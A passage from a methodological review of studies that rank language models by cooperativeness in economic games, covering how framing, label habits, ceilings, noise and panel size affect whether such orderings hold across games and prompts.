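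The prompts aren't exact translations. The Chinese and Arabic versions list the outcomes as penalties but then tell the player to maximize its reward. A model that mistook the penalties for rewards would always choose the cooperative option, since that option has the larger number whatever the other player does. Some of the cooperation in these two languages could therefore come from a misunderstanding. This doesn't seem to be the main reason the order changes, because the average correlation among the other three languages is only slightly higher, at 0.73.

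The study also splits the variation across all combinations of model, language and multiplier. Differences between the models' averages account for 45 percent. Another 35 percent comes from differences in how the models react to the language or multiplier, and only 7 percent from shifts that a language or multiplier produces in all models alike. Much of the effect of these framings therefore depends on the model, but the differences between the models' averages are still larger, so the broad grouping mostly stays the same.

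### Pre-filled answers

A prompt can also include a suggested answer. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested how strongly models follow a number that is already filled in. In one of their games, four players each take between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource, and each token is worth less as the group takes more. The group does best if everyone takes about 11.5 tokens, but self-interested players would take about 18.4 each.

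Each prompt contained a pre-filled number followed by one of four sentences. The neutral sentence ends "you can change it if you want", and the permissive one ends "select whatever number you prefer". The researchers read the probability of the pre-filled number directly from each model's output, which avoids the noise of sampling answers. Two of the numbers they tried were 18, the self-interested choice, and 26, which neither self-interest nor the good of the group recommends. The probabilities, in percent, were:

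| | 18, neutral | 18, permissive | 26, neutral | 26, permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 87 | 22 | 98 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96 | 18 | 27 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 91 | 61 | 90 | – |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 73 | 96 | 33 | 71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84 | 47 | 62 | 49 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | – | 0 | 27 | 0 |

When the pre-filled number is 18, the two sentences produce almost opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.83 among the six models with both figures. Llama 3.3 70B goes from the most likely to choose 18 to the least likely, and GPT-5.4 nano does the reverse. When the number is 26, the orders are similar, with a correlation of 0.75. The figures for 18 are harder to interpret because a model might choose 18 without any suggestion.

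These orderings rank models by how susceptible they are to a suggestion, not by how cooperative they are. A model that resists a greedy suggestion may resist a generous one just as strongly. On average, the permissive sentence reduced the influence of all six numbers that Montero-Porras and colleagues tried in this game, including 11, which is close to the best choice for the group.

Models could still change places in a ranking of cooperation if some accept suggested numbers more readily than others. Suppose one model always accepts the pre-filled number and another always takes 18. The first would take less from the resource than the second if the form suggested 11, and more if it suggested 26. A ranking measured without suggestions may therefore not hold when models buy or negotiate through pre-filled forms.

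### The orders side by side

The correlations below are Spearman's unless the table gives Kendall's *W*.

| Study | Models | Framings | What happened to the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobben and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma and Chicken | 14 | Story, with or without payoff numbers | Many pairs kept their order, but at least two almost certainly crossed |
| Same study, prisoner's dilemma | 14 | Story or bare payoffs | 12 models tied at zero in the bare game |
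| Same study, stag hunt | 14 | Story or bare payoffs | Almost no agreement (0.09) |
| Same study, Chicken | 14 | Story or bare payoffs | Broad groups held (0.85), with many near-ties |
| Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma | 3, all old | Business meeting or friends | Complete reversal (−1) |
| *Corrupted by Reasoning* | 2, far apart | Original game or community project | Held in a single narrative run |
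| *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* | 5 | Ten payoff multipliers | Partly held (*W* = 0.65, or 0.84 without Grok) |
| Same study | 5 | Five languages | Two groups mostly held (*W* = 0.74) |
| Montero-Porras and colleagues, susceptibility only | 6 | Neutral or permissive sentence | Nearly reversed for 18 (−0.83), mostly held for 26 (0.75) |

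## How response habits, ceilings and noise distort an ordering

A model's cooperation rate can also reflect response habits, such as choosing whichever option comes first, and it is less precise when it is based on fewer answers. The comparisons so far do not adjust for either problem. Habits unrelated to cooperation can keep models in the same order when the framing changes, and ceilings and noise can hide a real order.

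### Habits that pass for traits

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 language models 29 instruments that psychologists use on people. Five are the scales of a 300-item personality questionnaire. The other 24 measure attitudes to risk, some with questions and some with tasks such as choosing between lotteries. The analysis treats each answer as a sum:

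*answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise*

Here *m* is the midpoint of the answer scale, *θ* is the respondent's trait and *b* is their response bias. The sign *k* is +1 for items where a high answer indicates more of the trait and −1 where it indicates less. In a measure of anxiety, "I worry about things" is a +1 item and "I keep my cool" is a −1 item. An anxious respondent agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while a respondent who habitually gives high numbers agrees with both.

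Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 5, and a model of average anxiety has a habit that adds 1 point to every answer. It averages 4 on both worry items and cool-headed items. It looks anxious if the questionnaire has only worry items, and calm if it has only cool-headed ones. With equal numbers of both, and the cool-headed items reverse-scored, the habit cancels out and the model gets the correct score of 3.

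The correlation between the two averages also shows whether respondents in a group differ mainly in the trait or in the bias. It is negative if they differ mainly in the trait, because those who score high on the +1 items then tend to score low on the −1 items, and positive if they differ mainly in the bias. For the five personality traits, the correlations were between −0.82 and −0.69 among 20,993 people, and between 0.61 and 0.81 among the 56 models.

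If trait and bias are unrelated, a correlation of *ρ* means that bias accounts for (1 + *ρ*)/2 of the lasting differences between respondents. For anxiety, the correlation is 0.68 among models, which gives 84 percent, and −0.82 among people, which gives 9 percent. Across all five traits, bias accounts for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models and 9 to 16 percent between people. Five of the models gave the same number for every item, but excluding them only lowers the models' range to about 78 to 87 percent.

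The bias also made the instruments look reliable. When nearly all of an instrument's items pointed the same way, models that scored high on one item also scored high on the others. Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of reliability, reached 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally read as a sign of a real trait. On instruments where half of the items pointed the opposite way, the agreement between items fell to about zero and the models no longer kept a stable order.

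Most of the 56 models are small, so bias may account for less of the variation among leading models. The ten commercial models, which include versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, are too few to estimate this separately. They were less biased than the open models but still more biased than the average person.

### The same habit in a game

Meyer and colleagues studied questionnaires and risk tasks, not social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma, so their percentages don't apply to cooperation rates. The same problem can easily arise in games, though. Suppose model G would cooperate 40 percent of the time if it judged the moves only on their merits, but it has a habit that adds 30 percentage points to its chance of choosing whichever move is called A. Model H cooperates 60 percent of the time and has no such habit.

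| | A means cooperate | A means defect | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **G** | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| **H** | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If A is always the cooperative option, G ranks above H in the garden story, the rival-firms story and any other story that doesn't change their inclinations, so their order is stable but wrong. Swapping the labels exposes G's habit of choosing A, because G's rate drops by 60 points and H's stays the same.

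An experimenter can apply the test of Meyer and colleagues to a whole panel by correlating the models' cooperation rates under the two labelings. The signs are reversed here because a cooperation rate already counts in the direction of the trait, so a positive correlation *r* means that real differences outweigh the habit. The habit's share of the lasting differences between models is (1 − *r*)/2, which would be a quarter if *r* were 0.5.

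Studies of games don't always allow for this. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) always calls the cooperative move A and lists it first, and acknowledges that the effect of swapping the labels is an open question. In *FAIRGAME*'s (2025) prisoner's dilemma, A means defect. A model with a habit of choosing A would look cooperative in the first study and selfish in the second. Affonso avoids the problem by randomizing the labels and shuffling the options.

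These habits can be very strong when a model has no other reason to prefer an option. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six recent models on matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. When the payoffs treated both options alike, each model, after reasoning about the game, chose the first option at least 96 percent of the time in the matching role. When one option offered the matching player a much larger prize, the models chose it at least 95 percent of the time, averaged over both listing orders. Even letters that seem neutral can affect the choice. When Nemotron 3.5 Lightning answered without reasoning, it chose an option 48 percentage points more often if the option was labeled Z than if it was labeled W.

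*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found something similar in investment choices. Nine of 12 models strongly favored one label when the two investments were identical. Yet after a correction for position, all 12 consistently preferred an investment that was better in both return and risk. In a social dilemma, such a habit would therefore probably distort cooperation rates more for models with only a weak preference between the two moves than for models that clearly favor one.

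The habit is stronger in some tasks than in others. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), models and people chose songs from a randomly ordered list. Most models showed little position bias, and people showed more.

Balancing the labels keeps a habit from favoring cooperation or defection, but the habit can still distort the ordering. A model that always chooses the first option will cooperate in exactly 50 percent of balanced trials in every framing, so it will consistently rank above a model that weighs the payoffs and cooperates 40 percent of the time. Experimenters can detect the habit by reporting results for each labeling separately. They can also include a game in which one move is best whatever the other player does, like the check that Llama 3.2 3B failed when Cobben and colleagues removed the story.

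### Differences that habits don't explain

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for differences between models that neither response habits nor noise could explain. They asked ten open models to rate more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how funny, exciting or masculine each word is. Each model rated every word five times on each quality, producing about 74.9 million ratings. They treat each rating as the same sum used earlier for cooperation rates, with words in place of framings.

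The word effect, meaning the pattern shared across models, made up 32.1 percent of the variance on average. The interaction, meaning differences between models that are specific to particular words, made up 16.9 percent, ranging from 4.8 percent for how positive or negative a word is to 34.0 percent for how masculine or feminine it is. The remaining 51 percent came from the model effect and noise. When Kriegmair and Wulff simulated data without any interaction, the same analysis found almost none, so the 16.9 percent isn't a product of the method.

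A model's peculiarities on 13 of the qualities also predicted its peculiarities on the remaining one, explaining 1.7 to 3.4 times as much of the variation as another model's did. Models therefore seem to have lasting individual ways of judging words.

Meyer and colleagues found that a model's overall score on a scale mostly reflects bias. Kriegmair and Wulff set overall scores aside as possible bias and found individuality in the interactions, so the two results don't conflict.

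Their result doesn't support a stable ordering of models, though, because interactions cause crossovers. An overall ordering by cooperativeness depends on the model effects, which Kriegmair and Wulff treat as bias. In their study, a model that rates every word as highly moral might give more weight to morality or just favor high numbers. A game with balanced labels can better separate cooperativeness from a preference for a label, because that preference no longer consistently raises or lowers the cooperation rate.

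The individuality Kriegmair and Wulff found is closer to the if-then patterns of the children at summer camp. Similar patterns in games would make some crossovers predictable, but it is unknown whether models have them there. The models rated single words without context, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences persist in context or affect what models do.

### Ceilings, floors and ties

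A cooperation rate can't go above 100 percent or below zero, so a framing with a strong effect pushes the models' rates closer together. Suppose two models cooperate 60 and 80 percent of the time under a neutral wording, and a friendly story multiplies the odds of cooperation by 20 for both. Their rates rise to about 97 and 99 percent. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 2, even though the story affects both models equally. With 50 answers from each model, the expected difference is about one answer, so the order could easily reverse by chance.

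In percentages, the smaller gap counts as an interaction. Analyzing the log odds instead would show the same gap under both wordings, so the change would count as a level shift. Using log odds doesn't help when a model gives the same answer every time, because a model that cooperates in 50 out of 50 choices might have a true rate of 95 percent or 99.9 percent.

Loaded labels alone can cause a ceiling. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, the larger models cooperated in nearly 100 percent of their choices whenever the moves were called Cooperate and Defect, whatever the story or the payoffs. When the moves were called Circle and Square, all four models tested mixed cooperation and defection. An experimenter who used only the loaded labels could have concluded that the larger models were equally cooperative. In GT-HarmBench's bare prisoner's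 dilemma, by contrast, 12 of 14 models had a cooperation rate of zero.

Ties can produce a false order. If a program breaks ties alphabetically, two framings in which every model scores zero will yield identical rankings and a correlation of 1. Giving tied models their average rank avoids this and correctly leaves the correlation undefined. A better remedy is to run a small pilot and choose payoffs that keep most models well away from both ends of the scale.

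### Noise that hides a real order

Noise makes correlations smaller. The standard formula for this effect, called attenuation, is

*observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability in framing 1 × reliability in framing 2)*

Reliability here is the share of the variation in the measured rates that comes from real differences between the models. For example, suppose that the models' true rates are close to 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and correlate at 0.9 between two framings. The variance of the true rates is 100. With *n* independent answers per model, the noise variance is about 2,500/*n*, which gives:

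| Answers per model in each framing | Noise variance | Reliability | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 250 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

With ten answers per model, a nearly perfect order would look almost random. Two models with true rates of 60 and 50 percent, giving ten answers each, would rank in the wrong order about a quarter of the time and tie about a sixth of the time. The formula is for ordinary correlations, but noise weakens rank correlations in much the same way. Ten rounds of a repeated game usually give less information than ten independent answers, because each choice can depend on the previous ones.

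Researchers can correct for attenuation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root in the formula. In the row with 100 answers, 0.72/0.80 recovers the true 0.9. The reliability has to be estimated by repeating exactly the same prompt. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), which is about models that grade answers, points out that such repetition measures only sampling randomness and misses the effect of rewording the instructions. That would be a flaw in most uses of a score, but here the test is meant to measure the effect of rewording, and correcting for it would make an unstable order look stable.

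Poor scoring can also hide an order. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models several tests of knowledge and reasoning, each with 12 prompt templates. On the multiple-choice test ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between templates for four open models was 0.30 when a program compared the probabilities of the answer options, and 0.92 when another model judged whether the written answers were correct. On GPQA Diamond, the same change raised the correlation only from 0.15 to 0.50, so better scoring doesn't always restore a stable order. These tests measure accuracy, and the models are now old, but studies of cooperation also depend on a program to read the model's choice correctly.

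### Small panels and related models

Five models can be ordered in 120 ways. Only five of these have a rank correlation of at least 0.9 with a given order: the order itself and the four that swap one pair of neighbors. A correlation that high would therefore arise by chance about 4 percent of the time, one of 0.8 or more 7 percent of the time, and one of 0.7 or more 12 percent. With a panel of five, like that of Pal and colleagues, the correlation can meet the usual 5 percent standard only if the order is almost identical in both framings.

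Small panels are equally weak evidence of instability. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated how reliably a combined score from several safety tests distinguishes five models. The estimate was low, at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its 95 percent interval ran from 0.000 to 0.879, so the data are consistent with anything from a useless score to a very good one.

Adding models from the same family helps less than it seems to. Suppose a panel has three nearly identical models from each of two companies, and a framing might put either company's models on top. If the same company happens to come out ahead in two framings, and the order within each company is random, the rank correlation will average 0.77. Six unrelated models would reach that level by chance only about 5 percent of the time, but this panel would reach it about a third of the time, because the correlation depends mostly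 on a single comparison between the two companies.

Models from the same family aren't always similar. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly the same profile, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and its Lite version differed clearly. Researchers therefore need to measure how alike related models are before deciding how much each one adds to the evidence.

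Models from different companies can also be very similar. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) asked 16 models to rate the teaching in transcripts of mathematics lessons. The models' ratings agreed with one another more than with expert observers' ratings, which Hardy and Kim attribute mainly to similar training data. So a panel of 20 models probably amounts to fewer than 20 independent cases, even with one model per company.

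### What a fair test would look like

A fair test needs many models that are as unrelated as possible. If the observed rank correlation is 0.7, the 95 percent interval is roughly 0.35 to 0.88 with 20 independent models and 0.51 to 0.82 with 50. There may not be 50 unrelated models, so a realistic panel might have 30, chosen from as many developers as possible. Researchers should treat models from the same family as a group when calculating the intervals.

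Every model should face every framing, with the same payoffs in each. The framings should vary more than the setting, for example by describing the other player as a partner or a rival. All models would face the same opponents in either a single round against an unspecified player or a repeated game against fixed programs.

The number of framings needed is hard to know in advance. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* found that a model's ranking of 15 outcomes had a reliability of 0.348 across five measuring instruments, and estimated that reaching 0.80 would take about 38. *Measured or Real?* (2026), which measured how difficult test questions are for a given model, found a reliability of at most 0.65 with one prompt format. Averaging over 32 formats raised it to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than guessing. Cooperation rates may need more or fewer framings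 than these measures, so the number would have to be estimated in a pilot study.

A workable design with 20 framings could give each framing four versions by swapping which label means cooperate and which option comes first. Running each version 25 times would yield 100 answers per framing and 2,000 per model, or 60,000 for a panel of 30 models. That is manageable, since Foster collected 8,640 game decisions from each open model in a single condition. The experimenters would also need to count refusals and unreadable answers separately, so that they aren't counted as defections.

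The analysis should estimate how much of the variance comes from the models, the framings, the interaction between the two, label and position habits, and noise, with an interval for each. Running the same analysis on data simulated without an interaction, as Kriegmair and Wulff did, would show how much interaction the method finds when there is none. If cooperation rates vary widely across models but a model's rate under one labeling barely predicts its rate under the other, the ordering mostly reflects response habits.

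Finally, the researchers should use half the framings to predict which model of each pair will cooperate more in the other half, and record the predictions before collecting those answers. The two halves should contain different kinds of story, because predicting one garden story from another is too easy. They should score pairs within a few points of each other separately, since even a good method can do little better than guess their order. The predictions should also be more accurate than a ranking by general capability. If they hold for stories about neighbors but not for stories about firms, the ordering is useful only for choosing a model to deal with neighbors.

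## Whether the ordering extends to other games and later model versions

Changing the game is a stricter test of an ordering than changing only the story, because it changes what each choice earns. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player always earns less by cooperating, but in the stag hunt or Chicken, cooperating can be the better choice. A model could therefore cooperate in one game and not in another without being inconsistent. If the same models still cooperated more than the others in every game, that would be good evidence of a general inclination to cooperate, like the one Peysakhovich and colleagues found in people.

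### Twenty-five models in 38 games

Affonso made the broadest comparison, testing 25 models from seven developers over about 827,000 decisions. Ten of the 38 games count toward the cooperation rate: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, a shared resource that collapses if the players take too much, a restaurant bill split equally, and a bar that is worth visiting only when it isn't crowded. Across these ten games, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

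The models were much more alike in other kinds of game. Affonso measures the spread with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). It was 0.06 for coordination games, such as ones where both players want to settle on the same option, and 0.11 for games that test how many steps ahead a player reasons. The coefficient calculated from the published cooperation rates is 0.52. When scores are as close as they were in the coordination games, two models can swap ranks without it meaning much, so an ordering is most worth testing on cooperation.

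The experiment used ten games but hardly varied the framing. Affonso registered conditions with cover stories, goal instructions and persona prompts but did not run them at scale, so the ranking applies to neutral wording. Each published rate also pools all ten games, so the rates don't show whether the models rank the same way in the restaurant game and the public goods games. Anyone could check this with the public data.

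Sixteen of the 25 models, most of them small and cheap, played one another, copies of themselves and fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, with five trials per combination. The other nine were frontier models, including the four Claude models at the top of the ranking. They played only the fixed programs, with one trial per combination, so their rates are less precise. The top four have rates between 69.0 and 71.5 percent, each with a 95 percent interval about 13 to 16 points wide, so their order among themselves is unknown.

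The difference in opponents could distort the ranking more seriously. In rounds after the first, Claude Opus 4.6's opponent had cooperated in the previous round about 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, which was in the other group. Part of this gap comes from Opus's own cooperation, which tit-for-tat and similar programs return, but part comes from the choice of opponents.

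A rough correction is possible, because Affonso reports how often each model cooperated after its opponent had cooperated and after it had defected. The average of the two is the rate to expect if opponents cooperated half the time, leaving out first rounds. In percent:

| | Published rate | After cooperation | After defection | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 48.7 |
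| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8 | 83.6 | 0.3 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3 | 67.2 | 18.3 | 42.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8 | 68.5 | 5.1 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 14.3 | 22.2 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Opus's lead over Haiku shrinks from 32 points to 12, but the order of the models hardly changes. Across all 25, the rank correlation between the published and corrected rates is 0.97.

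Unlike the other models, Llama cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation. It would probably cooperate more than Opus against a program that always defects, and far less than Opus against one that always cooperates. So even within one set of games, the ranking depends on the mix of opponents.

### With and without a next round

Nine of Affonso's ten cooperation games last ten rounds (the bar game lasts twenty), and the prompt states the number. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, and some models cooperate much less in it. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1 percent of ninth rounds and in no tenth rounds. GPT-4.1 dropped from 47.1 percent to 1.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated in 56 to 59 percent of final rounds, far more than is typical of people. Ranked on final rounds alone, Gemini 3 Pro would be level with GPT-5 Nano, although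 its overall cooperation rate is 55 percentage points higher.

A game with a single round resembles a final round, except that the players have no history. Seven of Affonso's models also took part in GT-HarmBench, where they faced single-round dilemmas presented as stories. The two scores, in percent, are:

| | Cooperation rate in Affonso's repeated games | Both answers cooperative in GT-HarmBench's dilemmas |
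|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69 | 75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 | 84 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 49 |

The rank correlation is only 0.36. Both Gemini models were about 50 points or more ahead of both GPT-5 models in the repeated games and at least 31 points behind them in the stories, and these gaps are too large to be noise.

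Neither pair of models is simply more cooperative than the other, because they seem to cooperate for different reasons. GPT-5 Mini and Nano never cooperated in both answers when Cobben and colleagues removed the stories, so their cooperation depends on the story. The Gemini models' cooperation seems to depend on whether another round follows.

### Three games in the same format

A comparison between two studies varies the game, the wording and the opponents at once. GT-HarmBench isolates the effect of the game better because the same 15 models play several games in the same format.

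A scenario still counts only if a model's two answers produce the highest combined payoff. In the stag hunt, as in the prisoner's dilemma, both answers must therefore be cooperative. In 61 percent of the chicken scenarios, only mutual yielding counts. In 33 percent, one player yielding to the other also counts because it gives the same combined payoff. In the remaining 6 percent, the only outcome that counts is one player yielding to the other.

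The published scores give these rank correlations:

| Games compared | Rank correlation | If only mutual yielding counts in Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt | 0.55 | – |
| Prisoner's dilemma and Chicken | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Chicken and stag hunt | 0.10 | 0.00 |

A model's rank in the prisoner's dilemma thus somewhat predicts its rank in the other two games, but its rank in Chicken doesn't predict its rank in the stag hunt. These estimates are imprecise because they come from only 15 models. The 95 percent interval for the correlation of 0.55 runs from about 0.02 to 0.84, and it would be wider if it accounted for the five GPT models being related.

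Two models cause most of the mismatch between scores in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 8B both scored 85 percent in the stag hunt but only 18 and 27 percent, respectively, in the dilemma. Without them the correlation is 0.87, though dropping models after seeing their scores is bound to inflate it.

Gemini 3 Flash's scores fit a consistent policy, even though its rank changes from game to game. It also scored 91 percent in Chicken, so it cooperated in the two games where cooperating can serve a player's own interest and mostly defected in the one where it never does. Qwen3 8B's scores are harder to explain, because it had the lowest score of all in Chicken, where defecting risks the worst result for both players.

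### Fairness and trust

In the ultimatum game, the Claude models Affonso tested offered 40 to 50 percent of the sum, compared with an average of 40 percent in studies of people, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. This fits the models' order on cooperation, but a generous offer can also be meant to avoid a refusal. The same models played the dictator game, in which the recipient can't refuse, so comparing each model's gift there with its ultimatum offer would show how much of the offer is due to that motive.

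Trust games agree with the cooperation ranking at the extremes. On an index from 0 to 1, GPT-5 Nano had the lowest trust, at 0.03, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest, at 0.66. Between the extremes the order can change completely:

| | Cooperation rate | Trust index |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 49.4% | 0.45 |
| Ministral 14B | 37.5% | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 0.59 |

With only three models, this is weak evidence of a general reversal, but it does show that Llama's rank near the bottom for cooperation is a poor predictor of its level of trust.

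In the Nash demand game, a bargaining game, two players each demand a share of a sum, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than the total. Affonso concludes that cooperative models don't demand less, because demands stayed between 32 and 51 percent whatever a model's cooperation rate.

The evidence that a model's cooperativeness is unrelated to its demands is limited. The demands come from games between models, and the four most cooperative Claude models didn't play any. Models can also be ranked by their demands even when those demands fall in a narrow range. Affonso separately reports that Claude models demanded 32 to 41 percent and that OpenAI's newest models demanded more, which suggests that cooperative models may demand somewhat less. A rank correlation between cooperation and demands across all 25 models would test this.

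### Aggression

Standing firm in Chicken is the most aggressive move in these games. In Affonso's version, 20 of the 25 models chose it less than 9 percent of the time, so most of the models differ too little to give a clear order to compare.

The models in GT-HarmBench differed more. Nine of the 15 yielded in both answers in at least 90 percent of Chicken scenarios. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 40 percent, Qwen3 30B in 36 percent and Qwen3 8B in 27 percent. These three are also among the less cooperative models in the prisoner's dilemma, but DeepSeek V3.2 yielded in both answers in 93 percent of Chicken scenarios and cooperated in both in only 8 percent of dilemmas. Evidently a model can refuse to cooperate without being aggressive. DeepSeek may just be avoiding the worst outcome for itself, by defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and yielding in Chicken.

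Models became much more aggressive on average when Cobben and colleagues added a line to the prompt saying that the other player intended to yield. Across six models, crashes, in which both players stand firm, rose from an average of 6 percent of games to 26 percent. They rose to 38 percent when the line said that a binding contract committed the other player to yield. Standing firm is the better choice for a player who believes the line, but both players receive the same assurance, so they crash if both act on it. These averages don't show whether all six models reacted alike, or whether their order from most to least aggressive stayed the same.

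### Cooperative profiles and teamwork

If games measure something general about a model, they should help predict what it does outside them. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested this with 41 open models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). The models played six games in two groups of five players:

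- In the weakest-link game, everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort anyone makes.
- In two shared-pool games, players take tokens from a common pool. In one of them, they can also pay to fine members of their own group.
- In the collective-risk game, everyone may lose their savings unless total contributions reach a threshold.
- In the O-ring game, players draw on a common pool to improve their own work, and each group's output is the product of its members' quality, so one poor contribution can ruin it.
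- In a public goods game, players can keep tokens, give them to their own group, or give them to everyone.

A model's average choice in each game gives six numbers, which Kumar and colleagues call its cooperative profile.

They scored each game on a scale from 0, the best outcome for the group, to 1, the outcome of purely selfish play. On average, the Gemma 4 and OLMo families were the most cooperative, and Granite 4 and Nemotron the least. But the statistical model gives each language model the same effect in every game, so it treats any change in order between games as unexplained variation. The games also differed greatly in difficulty. Play was close to the group's best outcome in 64 percent of cases in the weakest-link game, but in only 0.5 percent in the shared-pool game without fines, where there may have been little order to find.

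The same models then worked as teams on scientific reports. Four teams of two or three copies took turns analyzing a dataset and writing it up, all paying for their computing from one budget. Another model graded each report for accuracy, quality and completeness. After controls for model size and several benchmark scores, higher values on the six measures went with better (+) or worse (−) reports as follows:

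| Measure | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort in the weakest-link game | + | − | − |
| Tokens taken from the shared pool | − | + | unclear |
| Tokens taken when fines are possible | + | − | + |
| Contributions in the collective-risk game | + | + | − |
| Withdrawals in the O-ring game | − | − | − |
| Gifts to the group in the public goods game | − | + | − |

Models that gave more to their group in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports. If a single cooperative tendency were behind both the games and the teamwork, the more cooperative choice should have gone with better reports throughout. Only O-ring withdrawals were related to all three grades in the same direction.

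Even that measure is hard to interpret as selfishness. Under the published rules, if every player withdraws 6 of a possible 10 tokens, both groups reach the target and each player gains 14 tokens. If every player withdraws 5, both groups fall short and each player loses 5. High withdrawals may therefore reflect greed or an effort to ensure that the group reaches its target.

The signs are less certain than the narrow published intervals suggest. The analysis uses 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions, but each model has the same profile in all its combinations, so there are only 41 independent profiles. The equation has no term for other lasting differences between models. The two shared-pool measures also have large and opposite effects on quality, +0.65 and −0.52, which often happens when two predictors are nearly identical. Kumar and colleagues present their result as a predictive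 association, not a causal one. The result gives some reason to test a model in several games before putting it in a team, but not to rank models on one scale of cooperativeness.

### Dilemmas with nothing to rank

Some games can't show whether the ordering holds because every model makes the same choice. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six recent models played single rounds of four dilemmas with plain payoffs and defected throughout. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) found the same for eight of nine models in the prisoner's dilemma. The exception was GPT-4o, by far the oldest of the nine, which often cooperated and often defected.

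Differences appeared once the prompt said how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Similarity can be a reason to cooperate even for a selfish player. If two players nearly always choose alike, one that cooperates can expect to meet cooperation. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good argument, since the choice doesn't cause the other player to do anything, and the models seem to be divided too:

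| | Cooperation as stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro | From never at 0 percent to always at 100 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Never, at any level |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Up to 70 percent at a similarity of 80, then back to never |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every level, rising slowly |

GPT-4o was the most cooperative model when the prompt didn't mention similarity, but six others had overtaken it by the time the stated similarity reached 100 percent. Claude Haiku was more cooperative than GPT-5.4 Mini at 80 percent and equally cooperative at 100. Kundu and colleagues collected only ten answers at each level, but that is enough to establish differences this large. The models that changed were not necessarily becoming kinder, because their written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff and seldom showed concern for the total.

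Each model's reactions may be predictable even when the ordering of models isn't. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel used a model's choices in five to ten scenarios to forecast its behavior in others. Across seven frontier models, the forecasts explained 51 percent of the variation on average and up to 70 percent. Such a forecast might be more useful than a general ranking to someone choosing a model for a particular job.

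### Reasoning effort

Many models can run with or without a stage of written reasoning before they answer, so even one version of a model can appear in a ranking as two different players. Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier findings, including those of *Corrupted by Reasoning*, that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less. Affonso's three comparisons show little sign of this:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
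|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 31.0% | 36.6% |

DeepSeek's R1 is a separately trained model, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Even in that comparison, the difference would move a model only one place in the ranking of 25.

Kumar and colleagues found no clear effect either. On their 0-to-1 scale, reasoning versions were 0.021 closer to selfish play, with a 95 percent interval from −0.067 to 0.110. The interval includes effects larger than 0.084, the typical difference between model families, so a moderate effect remains possible.

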